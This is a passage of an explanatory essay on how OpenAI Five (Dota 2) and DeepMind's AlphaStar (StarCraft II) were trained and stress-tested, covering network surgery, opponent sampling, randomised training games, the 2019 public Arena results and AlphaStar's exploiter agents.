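What OpenAI said about scripts is harder to judge. *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* lists the agent's mistakes in Vancouver as badly placed wards, unreasonable item choices and too few ambushes. The network chose where to put wards and when to ambush someone, but a script bought the items. If "item choices" means purchases, removing scripts might have helped with one of the three complaints. Cook also noticed the agent misusing a Refresher Shard, an item that only appears when a team kills Roshan for the third time, and suggested that the agent had little experience with it. No script was involved in that mistake. The item was available in training, but games seldom reached a third Roshan kill.

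### Changing the game without starting again

All these changes would have been simple if the developers could have retrained the agent from scratch each time, as they had usually done before. But OpenAI Five took months to train, and something important changed about every two weeks. Some of the changes were updates to the game by Valve, the company that makes Dota 2. The team moved to a new version of the game only eight days before its match against the world champions.

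OpenAI's answer was *surgery*, a set of methods for altering the network while preserving what it has learned. Suppose the developers want to show the agent a new piece of information, such as the time until the next *rune* (a power-up) appears. The network doesn't see the game directly. A program called an encoder, E, first turns the state of the game, s, into a list of numbers, which is the input to the policy π. The developers want the altered agent to begin by doing exactly what the old one did:

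π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every game state s.

*Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) gives the same condition. The condition compares the old and new agents on the same game state because the new agent takes a longer list of numbers as input, so the two can't receive the same list. If the developers enlarge the network without changing its inputs, the condition reduces to π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every list of inputs o.

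For a new input, one can meet the condition by giving it a weight of zero. **Here is an example with invented numbers.** One unit in the network receives two inputs, 4 and 3, multiplies them by its weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and adds the results:

y = (0.5 × 4) + (−0.2 × 3) = 1.4.

Now the developers add a third input, which happens to be 7.

| Starting weight for the new input | Output y |
|---|---|
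| 0 | 1.4 + (0 × 7) = 1.4 |
| 0.3 (picked at random) | 1.4 + (0.3 × 7) = 3.5 |

With the random weight, the later parts of the network receive 3.5 instead of 1.4. The agent plays badly, and training then makes large corrections that destroy what it had learned. With the zero weight, those parts still receive 1.4 at first, so the agent plays as it did before.

The zero doesn't stop the agent from learning to use the new input later. In ordinary gradient descent, a weight's correction is proportional to its input multiplied by the rate at which the training error changes with y. If that rate is 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, and a step size of 0.01 moves the new weight from 0 to −0.007. The weight keeps moving away from zero if the information is useful and stays near zero otherwise.

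Adding units inside the network takes a bit more care. If all the weights into and out of the new units start at zero, the units are identical, and training can't make them different. So the developers set the incoming weights at random and only the outgoing ones to zero. The new units then produce different outputs, which don't affect the rest of the network until training changes the outgoing weights. This didn't work for the network's memory, which feeds back into itself, so new units can't be kept separate from old ones. When OpenAI doubled the memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, three days after the losses in Vancouver, it used small random weights instead, as large as possible without noticeably lowering the agent's skill rating.

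Working out which weights to keep took a lot of manual work. Raiman and colleagues automated this by tracing which inputs interact with which weights. They tested their method on the network from the world-championship match by adding 12 new inputs per hero, and it transferred 98.68% of the weights.

The developers also had to perform surgery on past versions of the agent, because one in five training games was against them and they had to run on the new code. If surgery made a past version worse, it would stay worse, and the agent would be practising against weaker opponents than before.

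The condition preserves bad behaviour along with good. After the switch from five couriers to one, the agent still played as aggressively as it had learned to with five. Surgery allowed training to continue, but the agent had to unlearn the old style by playing.

### Handing over buyback

When a hero dies in Dota 2, the player can wait for it to come back or pay gold to revive it immediately, which is called *buyback*. Buying back can save a base under attack or waste gold that the team needs later. A script made this decision for OpenAI Five until the developers tried letting the network decide.

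The first attempt failed. The network initially used buyback worse than the script had, and because every hero in a self-play game runs on the same network, allies and enemies alike were now reviving at the wrong times. The agent began adapting the rest of its strategy to these games, and its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues think it would probably have recovered eventually, but perhaps only after repeating a large amount of training.

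The developers solved this by phasing the action in, slowly raising the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback from 0% to 100%. At 10%, for example, the agent got some practice at buying back, but in the other 90% of games it still played against opponents who bought back sensibly, so it had much less reason to change the rest of its play. If the agent's skill rating dropped, the developers went back and tried again more slowly. They used the same approach for other new features wherever they could, though the agent coped with most new versions of Dota 2 without it.

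Even when new actions were phased in, Berner and colleagues occasionally saw the agent learn very quickly never to use one. This makes sense if the action is a mistake in most situations and the agent's first attempts are clumsy. But once the agent stops trying the action, it won't discover the few situations where the action helps, or learn the parts of the game that depend on using it well. It then plays much as if the action were still restricted.

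OpenAI eventually succeeded in handing control of buyback to the agent. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* mentions instant revivals early in the game as one of the unconventional methods that helped the agent beat the world champions in the spring of 2019. It is unclear how much stronger control of buyback made the agent. Its rating rose faster from around the time of the handover, but OpenAI calculated all the ratings using the final rules and version of the game. Earlier versions of the agent had never practised under those conditions, so their ratings are probably too low.

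### What surgery cost

Over ten months, OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries and many that failed. To find out how much time surgery had saved, the team trained a second agent in 2019, called Rerun, using the final rules and network from the start. Rerun took two months, so retraining from scratch after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken about 40 months instead of ten. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since in practice they would have made fewer changes.

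But Rerun also played much better than the original, winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. By the world-championship match, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. Rerun used about 150, or roughly 20% as much, and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

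Surgery caused only part of that gap. Rerun also benefited from what the team had learned about training settings, and it skipped the experiments that hadn't worked. It could not have come first, because the final rules and code came out of the original run. Still, Berner and colleagues conclude that the agent trained through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than one trained from scratch could reach.

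Early on, the developers tried varying *team spirit*, a setting for how far the five heroes share their rewards, from game to game. They soon gave up on that, but surgery couldn't easily remove parts of a network, so 128 numbers from the experiment stayed in place. Much later, a team member who was debugging a failed surgery set all 128 to zero, and the agent improved, winning about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Changing the same numbers in other random directions always made the agent worse, and the team never worked out why setting them to zero helped.

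Rerun also produced evidence that lifting a restriction late can be useful. The Divine Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone, including the enemy, can pick it up. In the original run, the item was introduced after five months of training and caused no obvious trouble. When the developers made it available in Rerun, the agent started using it and its skill fell, whereas its skill kept rising with the item banned. Berner and colleagues suspect that a valuable weapon changing hands made rewards too erratic to learn from, and that the original agent avoided this problem because its heroes already shared their rewards completely when the Rapier was introduced. If they are right, the original ban had unintentionally kept the item out of training until the agent could cope with it.

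### Winning with scripts still in place

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A script still controlled which items it bought, the order in which its heroes improved their abilities, which items it kept ready for use, and the courier's movements. After Vancouver, OpenAI had wanted to remove the "last pieces of scripted logic", but apart from buyback, most of them remained.

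The match rules hadn't changed much either, as OpenAI had announced beforehand that they would be similar to those at The International. The company attributed the turnaround to eight times more training compute, which took the agent from about 10,000 years of simulated play to about 45,000. The new version beat the Vancouver version 99.9% of the time, though on an update of the game that only the new one had trained on. This suggests that practice mattered more than removing the remaining restrictions. Berner and colleagues nevertheless believe that the agent could have become stronger without its scripts, but they saw no reason to do the work once it was playing at a superhuman level.

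The result is less clear-cut as evidence about the match rules, because OG had to obey them too. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so OG could not use the other 100 against the agent. The small pool probably also gave the agent an advantage. It had spent ten months on this version of the game, whereas professionals play the full one. After the Vancouver matches, Brockman said in a comment quoted by gwern that the professionals weren't familiar with the best strategies for the pool. The agent could also compare all 4,900,896 possible match-ups of two five-hero teams before choosing. In the first game against OG, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick.

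OpenAI had tried to widen the hero pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. Play with the new heroes reached about the level of the top 5% of players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional standard in time. The pool instead shrank by one because a game update had changed the hero Lich too much.

The scripts were riskier than the match rules because they didn't restrict OG. A human player could buy items that the agent never bought, which is how Pajkatt had beaten the one-on-one bot in 2017. OpenAI kept the purchasing script but randomly altered the purchases in training games, so the agent had at least met opponents with other items. That may be why OpenAI could keep this script for a match against the world champions. But two games against conventional professionals were only a limited search for exploits, and five days later OpenAI let the public play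 against the agent.

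## OpenAI Five: widening the range of training games and testing it in public

OpenAI Five's ability to cope with public opponents depended largely on how varied its training games had been. Copies of one agent tend to play alike, so the developers varied the games by using earlier versions of the agent as opponents and randomising the game conditions.

### Old versions as opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", its name for the forgetting that self-play is prone to.

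Some past versions make better opponents than others, since the agent learns little from beating one that can barely play. Berner and colleagues describe how the training system chose. Each past version i has a quality score q_i, and the system picks it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every ten training iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version wins a game, its score stays the same. If it loses, its score drops:

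q_i ← q_i − η / (N × p_i),

where N is the number of past versions in the pool and η is 0.01.

The division by p_i corrects for how often the system picks each version. Suppose the current agent beats version i with probability w_i. In one game against a past version, the expected drop in q_i is the chance of picking version i, times the chance of beating it, times the size of the drop:

p_i × w_i × η / (N × p_i) = η × w_i / N.

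The p_i cancels, so how fast a version's score falls depends on how easily the current agent beats it. Without the correction, some versions would lose points faster just because they played more often.

In an invented example, the pool has 100 past versions, and the current agent beats version A in 90% of games and version B in 50%. On average, A's score falls by 0.01 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.00009 per game and B's by 0.00005. If nothing else changes, after 50,000 games A's score has fallen 2 points further than B's. Since e² ≈ 7.4, the system now picks B about seven times as often as A.

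Scores never go up, and how often an old version is picked depends on the differences between scores. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to drop, so it is gradually picked more often. A version whose score is 5 points below another's is picked about 1/148 as often, so the agent may train for a long time before it plays a version it has forgotten how to beat.

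When the agent was improving quickly, its older versions soon had very low scores, so it played few of them. Later, as progress slowed, it played a much wider range. But these opponents all came from the same training run, so in these games the agent could only face strategies that some version of it had already used.

### Random attributes, heroes and items

Randomisation could take the agent into situations that no version of it would have reached by itself. OpenAI Five reused the randomisations written for the one-on-one bot, so heroes started training games with slightly altered levels, gold, armour, speed, strength and so on. Berner and colleagues wanted this to prepare the agent for human strategies, help it discover skills whose benefits come late, and keep it from getting stuck on a mediocre strategy, which is more likely when the game is very repetitive.

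The system also picked both teams' heroes at random from the pool, so the agent practised with awkward combinations as well as good ones. Training with more heroes slowed learning surprisingly little. In a separate experiment, the team trained agents on hero pools of different sizes and tested them all with the same five heroes, which favoured agents trained on smaller pools. Even so, early in training, an agent with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. This seems at odds with OpenAI's failure to bring a pool of 25 up to professional standard in time for its match against the world champions. One explanation OpenAI considered is that the agent had already played the original heroes for months and had to reach the same level with the new ones.

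Items were harder to randomise well. Training randomly altered the scripted purchases, but Berner and colleagues point out that a team with random items is likely to play worse, because the standard purchases were carefully chosen. So the agent often saw unusual items used by a weakened opponent, whereas a human who buys something unusual, as Pajkatt did in 2017, generally has a plan for it. Even so, the finished agent did well against people who bought a wide variety of items.

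### Making Roshan easier to kill

More self-play probably wouldn't have taught the agent to fight the monster Roshan. Early in training the agent was far too weak, and every attempt went badly. By the time it was strong enough to win, it had learned never to go near Roshan, so it couldn't discover that the fight had become worthwhile. The copies it played against had also learned to avoid Roshan, so they never punished it for leaving the rewards alone.

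The developers set Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and the normal amount. Berner and colleagues don't give the distribution, but if every value was equally likely, Roshan had less than a tenth of its normal health in one game out of ten. Even a weak team could kill it then and collect the rewards. Once the agent had learned that Roshan was worth attacking when nearly dead, it could try attacking when Roshan had gradually more health.

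With Roshan's health randomized, the agent still had to learn when it could win the fight. A bonus for attacking Roshan might have taught it to attack even when that was a bad idea.

### Lane assignments: a fix that may not have been needed

At one stage, the agent's five heroes habitually stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came near. This earned quick rewards, but the team missed the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. A hero who left the group would probably have done worse at first, so small changes in behaviour didn't break the habit.

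To break it up, the developers assigned each hero to a random selection of lanes at the start of a training game. A hero lost reward if it left those lanes before a randomly chosen time, after which it could go anywhere.

Berner and colleagues conclude that the lane assignments may not have been necessary. The finished agent moved its heroes around the map even more than human teams do, which made the fix look successful. But the team later ran an *ablation*, a test in which researchers remove one component and train again, and found that the assignments had provided little benefit.

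They don't say why. Perhaps other improvements had already solved the problem, or more training would have solved it. OpenAI's Przemysław Dębiak gave some support to the second idea in a Reddit question-and-answer session archived by gwern. He said many things the team had expected to be extremely hard for the agent turned out to be fairly easy. His best example was moving heroes around the map early in the game, even though this means giving up some immediate reward.

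So the developers saw a real problem and designed a sensible remedy, and the problem went away, but the remedy may have contributed almost nothing. The same could be true of other fixes in this project. A full-size training run was too expensive to repeat for every component, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they set many details, including some large ones, without a full ablation. They report no ablation for Roshan's health.

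In the lane ablation, OpenAI measured skill by playing agents against a fixed set of reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. This measure could have missed a benefit from lane assignments against humans who spread out across the map.

### The audience chooses the heroes

The third game of the August 2018 Benchmark was the first public test designed to put OpenAI Five at a disadvantage, with the audience choosing its heroes. The agent started with an estimated 2.9% chance of winning and raised it to 17% at one point, but lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

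The 2.9% came from an output that the team had added to the network to predict the winner during a game (OpenAI, 2018). To rate a line-up, they created a fake opening frame with those heroes and recorded the prediction. They did this for all 11 million possible match-ups so that the agent could choose its heroes. The network had learned to make these predictions from self-play, so 2.9% was roughly its chance of beating a copy of itself that had the better heroes.

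The loss is therefore poor evidence of an exploit. The agent had practised with random line-ups and correctly predicted that this one would probably lose. Even an excellent player can lose with a bad enough team. A second game with the line-ups swapped would have been a better test of how well the agent played. In most of its other matches the agent chose its own heroes, so opponents couldn't force such a line-up on it.

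In April 2019, the world champions OG looked for a weakness in OpenAI Five's play. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes their first line-up as designed to exploit the agent's supposed trouble with early ambushes and randomness. OG lost both games. Afterwards, their player N0tail said that with 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see).

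Alex Irpan, who quoted that interview on his blog, expected someone to find an exploit once the public could play against OpenAI Five. People had found exploits against the one-on-one bot in 2017, and he thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

### Four days against the public

From April 18 to April 21, 2019, OpenAI ran the Arena, a public website where people could play with or against OpenAI Five. One aim was to find out how far the agent was "exploitable" or could "otherwise be reliably beaten".

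The agent did not learn during the event. OpenAI's David Farhi said on Reddit that the team had frozen a version a few days earlier. As WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, this allowed teams to repeat whatever had worked. The freeze also made the Arena a rough test of how exploitable the agent was. Players used Reddit and Discord to share what they found.

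The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games, to 29 of those teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came in game 459, just over six hours after the Arena opened. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes.

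The published win rate, 99.4%, includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. OpenAI counted these as wins because people often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Leaving out all the abandoned games gives a slightly lower figure:

| Games counted | Agent's wins | Agent's losses | Win rate | Loss rate |
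|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,215 | 42 | 99.4% | 0.58% |
| Without abandoned games | 4,075 | 42 | 99.0% | 1.02% |

GamesBeat pairs the 4,075 wins with the 99.4%, which was calculated from the larger total. The second row probably understates the agent's strength, since most of the people who quit would presumably have lost. The loss rate nearly doubles in that row, but by either count the agent was very hard for the average visitor to beat.

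Neither figure measures the worst case, because both are averages over the teams that happened to play. Most of those teams also had little time to look for a weakness, since the average was 7,257 / 3,193 ≈ 2.3 games per team and N0tail had talked about needing dozens.

### The team that won ten times

Nearly a quarter of the agent's losses were to a single team, which won ten games. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three other teams with three wins in a row, but with 29 winning teams that would require at least 44 losses.)

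ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak in which the team used the same method each time, called *split-pushing*. Its players avoided big fights and attacked along separate lanes. They also killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the humans' base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the agent's heroes struggled to break in. The human players used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and slip away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and they quickly destroyed the agent's *Ancient*, the building whose destruction ends the game, once it was exposed. The agent was slow to defend it.

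If the team really won ten games in a row, this is strong evidence of an exploit. A team with a 74% chance of winning each game would win all of a given ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this team's chance was probably higher, unless it played many more games and the streak was its best run. OpenAI Five won over 99% of its Arena games, but it may have been losing at least three-quarters of its games against this team.

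The method suited the agent's weaknesses. Berner and colleagues say that early in its training, OpenAI Five focused so much on group fights that it fell far behind when the other team avoided them. The final version could also hold back and gather resources, but it still relied heavily on large battles. Copies of an agent that tends to fight in a group will rarely avoid fighting each other for a whole game, so OpenAI Five probably had little practice against teams that did.

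Self-play could also make the agent too cautious. Dębiak said on Reddit that the agent greatly underestimated how well a five-hero attack would work against humans. It had only used such attacks against copies of itself, which coordinated their defence much better than people do.

### Other weaknesses players reported

The agent had trouble with invisible enemies at the Benchmark, possibly from lack of practice. By the Arena, it had trained with them for about nine months and still hadn't learned how to respond. Greg Brockman said the agent could learn to handle invisibility, but he called scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training". The two problems may be connected, because Dota players usually reveal invisible enemies with items they have to buy, such as sentry wards and dust, and a script decided when the agent bought such consumable items. Training could have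 improved how the agent used these items, but not when it bought them.

Players wanted to know why the agent sometimes placed four wards in the same spot. OpenAI's Susan Zhang suspected it was making room in its inventory for more valuable items. Dębiak was fairly sure the agent had been better at placing wards eight months earlier, at the Benchmark. If so, it had lost some of this skill while improving at the game as a whole, and its overall skill rating would not have shown the loss.

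At the Benchmark, a human player cast Fissure, a spell that puts a barrier across the ground. PC Gamer reports that the barrier cut off the agent's hero, which stood still until it died. During the Arena, a Reddit user argued that the agent couldn't see where the barrier was and could only infer it when a hero's path changed unexpectedly. Zhang agreed that the team had missed some observations.

This gap differs from the others because the agent lacked information that every human player has, even though it may have met Fissure in thousands of training games. Learning can make up for some of this. OpenAI found in 2018 that the agent had learned to walk out of an area under fire that it could not see, because it noticed its health falling, but it had not learned to avoid walking in. More varied training games would not have fixed that, but adding the missing input could. Another OpenAI developer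 said on Reddit that the team had sometimes taken a long time to realise that they were holding the agent back, for instance by not letting it see and attack a certain hero's missile.

### Did it know how to play Dota?

Some players saw these weaknesses as evidence that the agent didn't really understand the game, a complaint that appears several times in the Reddit session archived by gwern. One player wrote that the agent reacted to what it could see and seemed unable to guess that a missing enemy might be planning an ambush. Another attributed its wins to superhuman precision in fights and saw no sign that it understood the big picture.

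In reply to a similar question, Jonathan Raiman said that the agent's internal predictions showed it committing to particular towers and objectives 60 to 90 seconds in advance. This is evidence of planning, though choosing a tower to attack is easier than working out what a hidden opponent is doing. The failure to protect the Ancient supports the critics on a more specific point, since anyone who understands Dota knows that a team loses the game when it loses its Ancient.

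Brockman was more interested in whether people could take advantage of such gaps. After the Arena, he told GamesBeat that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The list of winners largely supports this. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, well inside the top 1% of Dota players. If a simple trick had worked, it should have spread through the Reddit threads and let ordinary players win too. Irpan's prediction therefore seems to have been half right, since someone did find a strategy that the agent had trouble with, but it took skill and coordination to carry out.

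Brockman also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". That is a lot to conclude from four days of play in which one team apparently learned to beat the agent repeatedly, but the Arena does show that OpenAI Five was much less fragile than a bot that anyone could beat after reading about the right trick.

OpenAI retired the agent from competition after the event, so it never faced the ten-win team again after practising against split-pushing. Nobody knows whether Rerun, the stronger agent OpenAI trained a few weeks later, would have defended its Ancient better.

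## AlphaStar: training agents whose job is to find weaknesses

OpenAI relied largely on human players to find exploits in its Dota 2 agents. DeepMind, working on StarCraft II at about the same time, did part of this search during training by having some agents practise beating others.

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to *scout*, or send units out to see what the opponent is doing. They choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units.

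### Ten wins, then a loss

In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. TLO was playing Protoss, which isn't his usual race, but MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept the results secret until January 24, 2019, when it showed the games on a live stream. MaNa played AlphaStar once more during the stream and won.

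The ten wins are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because "AlphaStar" was a group of agents and the two players faced a different one in each game. MaNa could get used to how these agents played, but he couldn't try the same trick twice on the same agent. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that DeepMind's David Silver described the five chosen agents as the least exploitable set in the training pool. That calculation could only account for strategies that agents in the pool used.

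In the live game, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base while its army was on the way to attack him. They could do only limited damage, but the whole army turned back. When it arrived, MaNa flew his units away, and when it set off again, he brought them back. This description comes from a passage posted in the comments under Young's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* (2019). StarCraft players call the tactic *harassment*, and it is common in games between people. Synced reports that AlphaStar kept making the same mistake while its economy slowed down. On the fan site TL.net, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, which beat AlphaStar's Stalkers. A reader who had watched the replay commented there that AlphaStar had been more or less winning before it got stuck on the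 harassment.

The agent that MaNa beat differed from the earlier ones in several ways. The figures for simulated play come from GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*, and most of the rest comes from DeepMind.

| | Agents that beat MaNa | Agent that lost to MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Everything its units could see, all at once | About one screen at a time, with a camera it had to move |
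| Training | Up to 14 days | 7 days |
| Simulated play | Up to 200 years | About 20 years |
| MaNa's earlier games against AlphaStar agents | 0 to 4 | 5 |

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had flaws that MaNa had learned to exploit.

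Each explanation is plausible. The new agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, and good camera control would have helped with both. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. Shared flaws are also possible, since it isn't known whether any agent in training had harassed an opponent the way MaNa did.

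Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the main reasons for the loss. But he also looked at games from the public ladder in the summer of 2019, posted by players who believed they had faced AlphaStar. Their opponent made mistakes such as blocking itself into its own base with buildings or sticking to a plan that wasn't working. These mistakes make it harder to blame the loss on a week less training, though the later agents also had to use a camera.

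On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera agent was almost as strong as one that could see the whole map, which suggested that the camera made little difference. But those ratings came only from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they could miss a weakness the agents shared. To separate the causes, MaNa would have had to try the same harassment against a December agent and a fully trained camera agent, preferably several times.

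In a reply to a reader, Young suggested how agents could come to share a weakness. If harassment doesn't work well between agents, the ones that try it lose and drop out of the pool. The survivors then face no harassment and may eventually lose their defences against it. Some strategies did disappear this way. DeepMind says the agents favoured quick attacks with photon cannons (buildings that shoot) early in training, and later discarded them as too risky.

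### Main agents and exploiters

In October 2019, DeepMind introduced a redesigned system, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). The new agents played all three races, had to use a camera, and had a stricter limit on how fast they could act.

The first AlphaStar already trained in a league, where some agents had special goals such as beating one particular rival. The new version gave the agents fixed roles. DeepMind compares the idea to practising with a friend who plays to expose your mistakes rather than to become the best player.

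For each race there was one *main agent*, one *main exploiter* and two *league exploiters*, which makes twelve agents in all. Main agents tried to beat everyone, and DeepMind entered them in matches against people. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. Training went like this:

1. All twelve agents started as networks trained to imitate human games.
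2. Each agent played games against opponents chosen according to its role, and learned from the results.
3. Every so often, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent, which joined the league as a permanent opponent.
4. After saving a copy of an exploiter, the system might *reset* the exploiter to the imitation network, so that it started again from human-like play.

| Agent | Opponents | When the system saved a copy | Reset afterwards? |
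|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% old main agents it could no longer beat and saved main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their older versions if it won less than 20% | When it beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | All saved players | When it beat all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

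Suppose a main exploiter discovers that the Protoss main agent, like the other two main agents, defends badly against early flying units. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games, the system saves a copy of it, and the main agents keep playing this copy until they can beat it. The system also resets the exploiter to human-like play. Without this reset, it would probably look for small variations on the same attack, whereas starting over gives it a chance to find something different.

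A main exploiter was reset after at most 4 billion steps. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second, so an attempt lasted at most about 22 hours.

Exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, and many were easy to beat with the right counter-strategy. Among the saved Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. After 44 days of training, the league contained almost 900 saved players.

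### Choosing whom to play

Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar met harder opponents more often. It chose among saved players by a method called *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which works directly from win rates. If w_B is the learning agent's chance of beating saved player B, then

probability of choosing B = f(w_B) / (the sum of f(w_C) over every available player C).

The standard choice for f is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, where a larger p puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. If the agent always beats an opponent, then w = 1 and f(w) = 0, so they never play. A second version, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents of about the agent's own level.

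**Here is an example with three saved players**, using invented win rates and p = 2.

| Saved player | Agent's win rate | (1 − w)² | Share of games | w(1 − w) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| B | 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

Under the standard rule, the agent plays C in 0.64 / (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.64) ≈ 71% of games. Under the second rule, it plays B most often. This helps an exploiter that has just been reset, since it would learn little from losing nearly every game to a much stronger agent. Struggling main agents also used the second rule.

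The standard rule matters most when the league contains a single strong exploit. Imagine 100 saved players, of which the agent beats 99 in 95% of games and loses to the last one 90% of the time. If it picked opponents at random, only 1% of its games would be against the exploit, and learning to counter it completely would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. Training might well ignore it. With the standard rule and p = 2, the exploit gets

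0.9² / (0.9² + 99 × 0.05²) ≈ 77%

of the games. As the agent learns to beat it, its share falls again. AlphaStar's system also kept updating its estimates of the win rates, so a forgotten opponent would soon come back, whereas in OpenAI Five's simpler pool this could take a long time.

### Strategies copied from people

The selection rule helps only after an agent in the league has found the exploit. Exploits are hard to find in StarCraft II because an agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and receives a win or loss signal only after thousands of steps.

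Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building flying units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To find out that flying units are worthwhile, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then control the new units well. OpenAI Five had a similar problem with Roshan, but its developers could make Roshan easier to kill. StarCraft II has no single obstacle like that for developers to make easier.

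**Imitating people can make a rare strategy common enough for an agent to learn from.** Suppose, for illustration, that a strategy needs ten unusual choices in a row, and an agent makes each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the strategy in 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³ of its games, so it will almost certainly never do so in 100 million games. If imitating people raises each chance to 50%, the agent will complete the strategy in 0.5¹⁰ of its games, or about one in a thousand. That is about 100,000 times in 100 million games.

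DeepMind trained the imitation networks on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. These agents could build every unit in the game and already ranked above 84% of human players. To keep them from losing what they had learned from human games, later training penalised them when their choice of actions differed greatly from the imitation network's. The main agents also got extra reward in some games for following a strategy taken at random from a human game. The system summarised each strategy by its *build order* (the first 20 buildings and units) and everything else the player made during the game.

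So the exploiters began their search from strategies that people use. This was a sensible place to look for weaknesses that human opponents might find, but the exploiters would have trouble reaching any strategy that was rare in the recordings.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller-scale ablations on one map, with only Protoss playing against Protoss. They rated the agents' strength on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603. The first set of tests covered human data and used no exploiters.

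| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was worse than the "very easy" bot, though it might have improved with more training, since these runs were much shorter than the full one. Human games were much more useful when they continued to influence training. Starting from the imitation network and then training without the penalty for departing from it added only 84 points to pure imitation, and including the penalty added another 380.

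A second set of tests compared leagues using *relative population performance*, which measures how well one league does against another when each side plays its best mixture of agents.

| League | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, and they made more difference to the league as a whole than to the main agent's rating. This is good evidence that exploiters work, but every opponent in the tests was another agent. Twenty of the opponents used for the ratings were league exploiters from the full training run, so an agent that had practised against league exploiters may have had an advantage.

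The researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents. An agent trained only by self-play had a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,273 for one trained only on saved players with the prioritised method. But the self-play agent won only 46% of games against the past version of itself that it found hardest, while the other agent won 70%. A developer looking only at ratings would have picked the agent more prone to forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. Mixing the two methods gave the best result on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%.

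### Anonymous games on the public ladder

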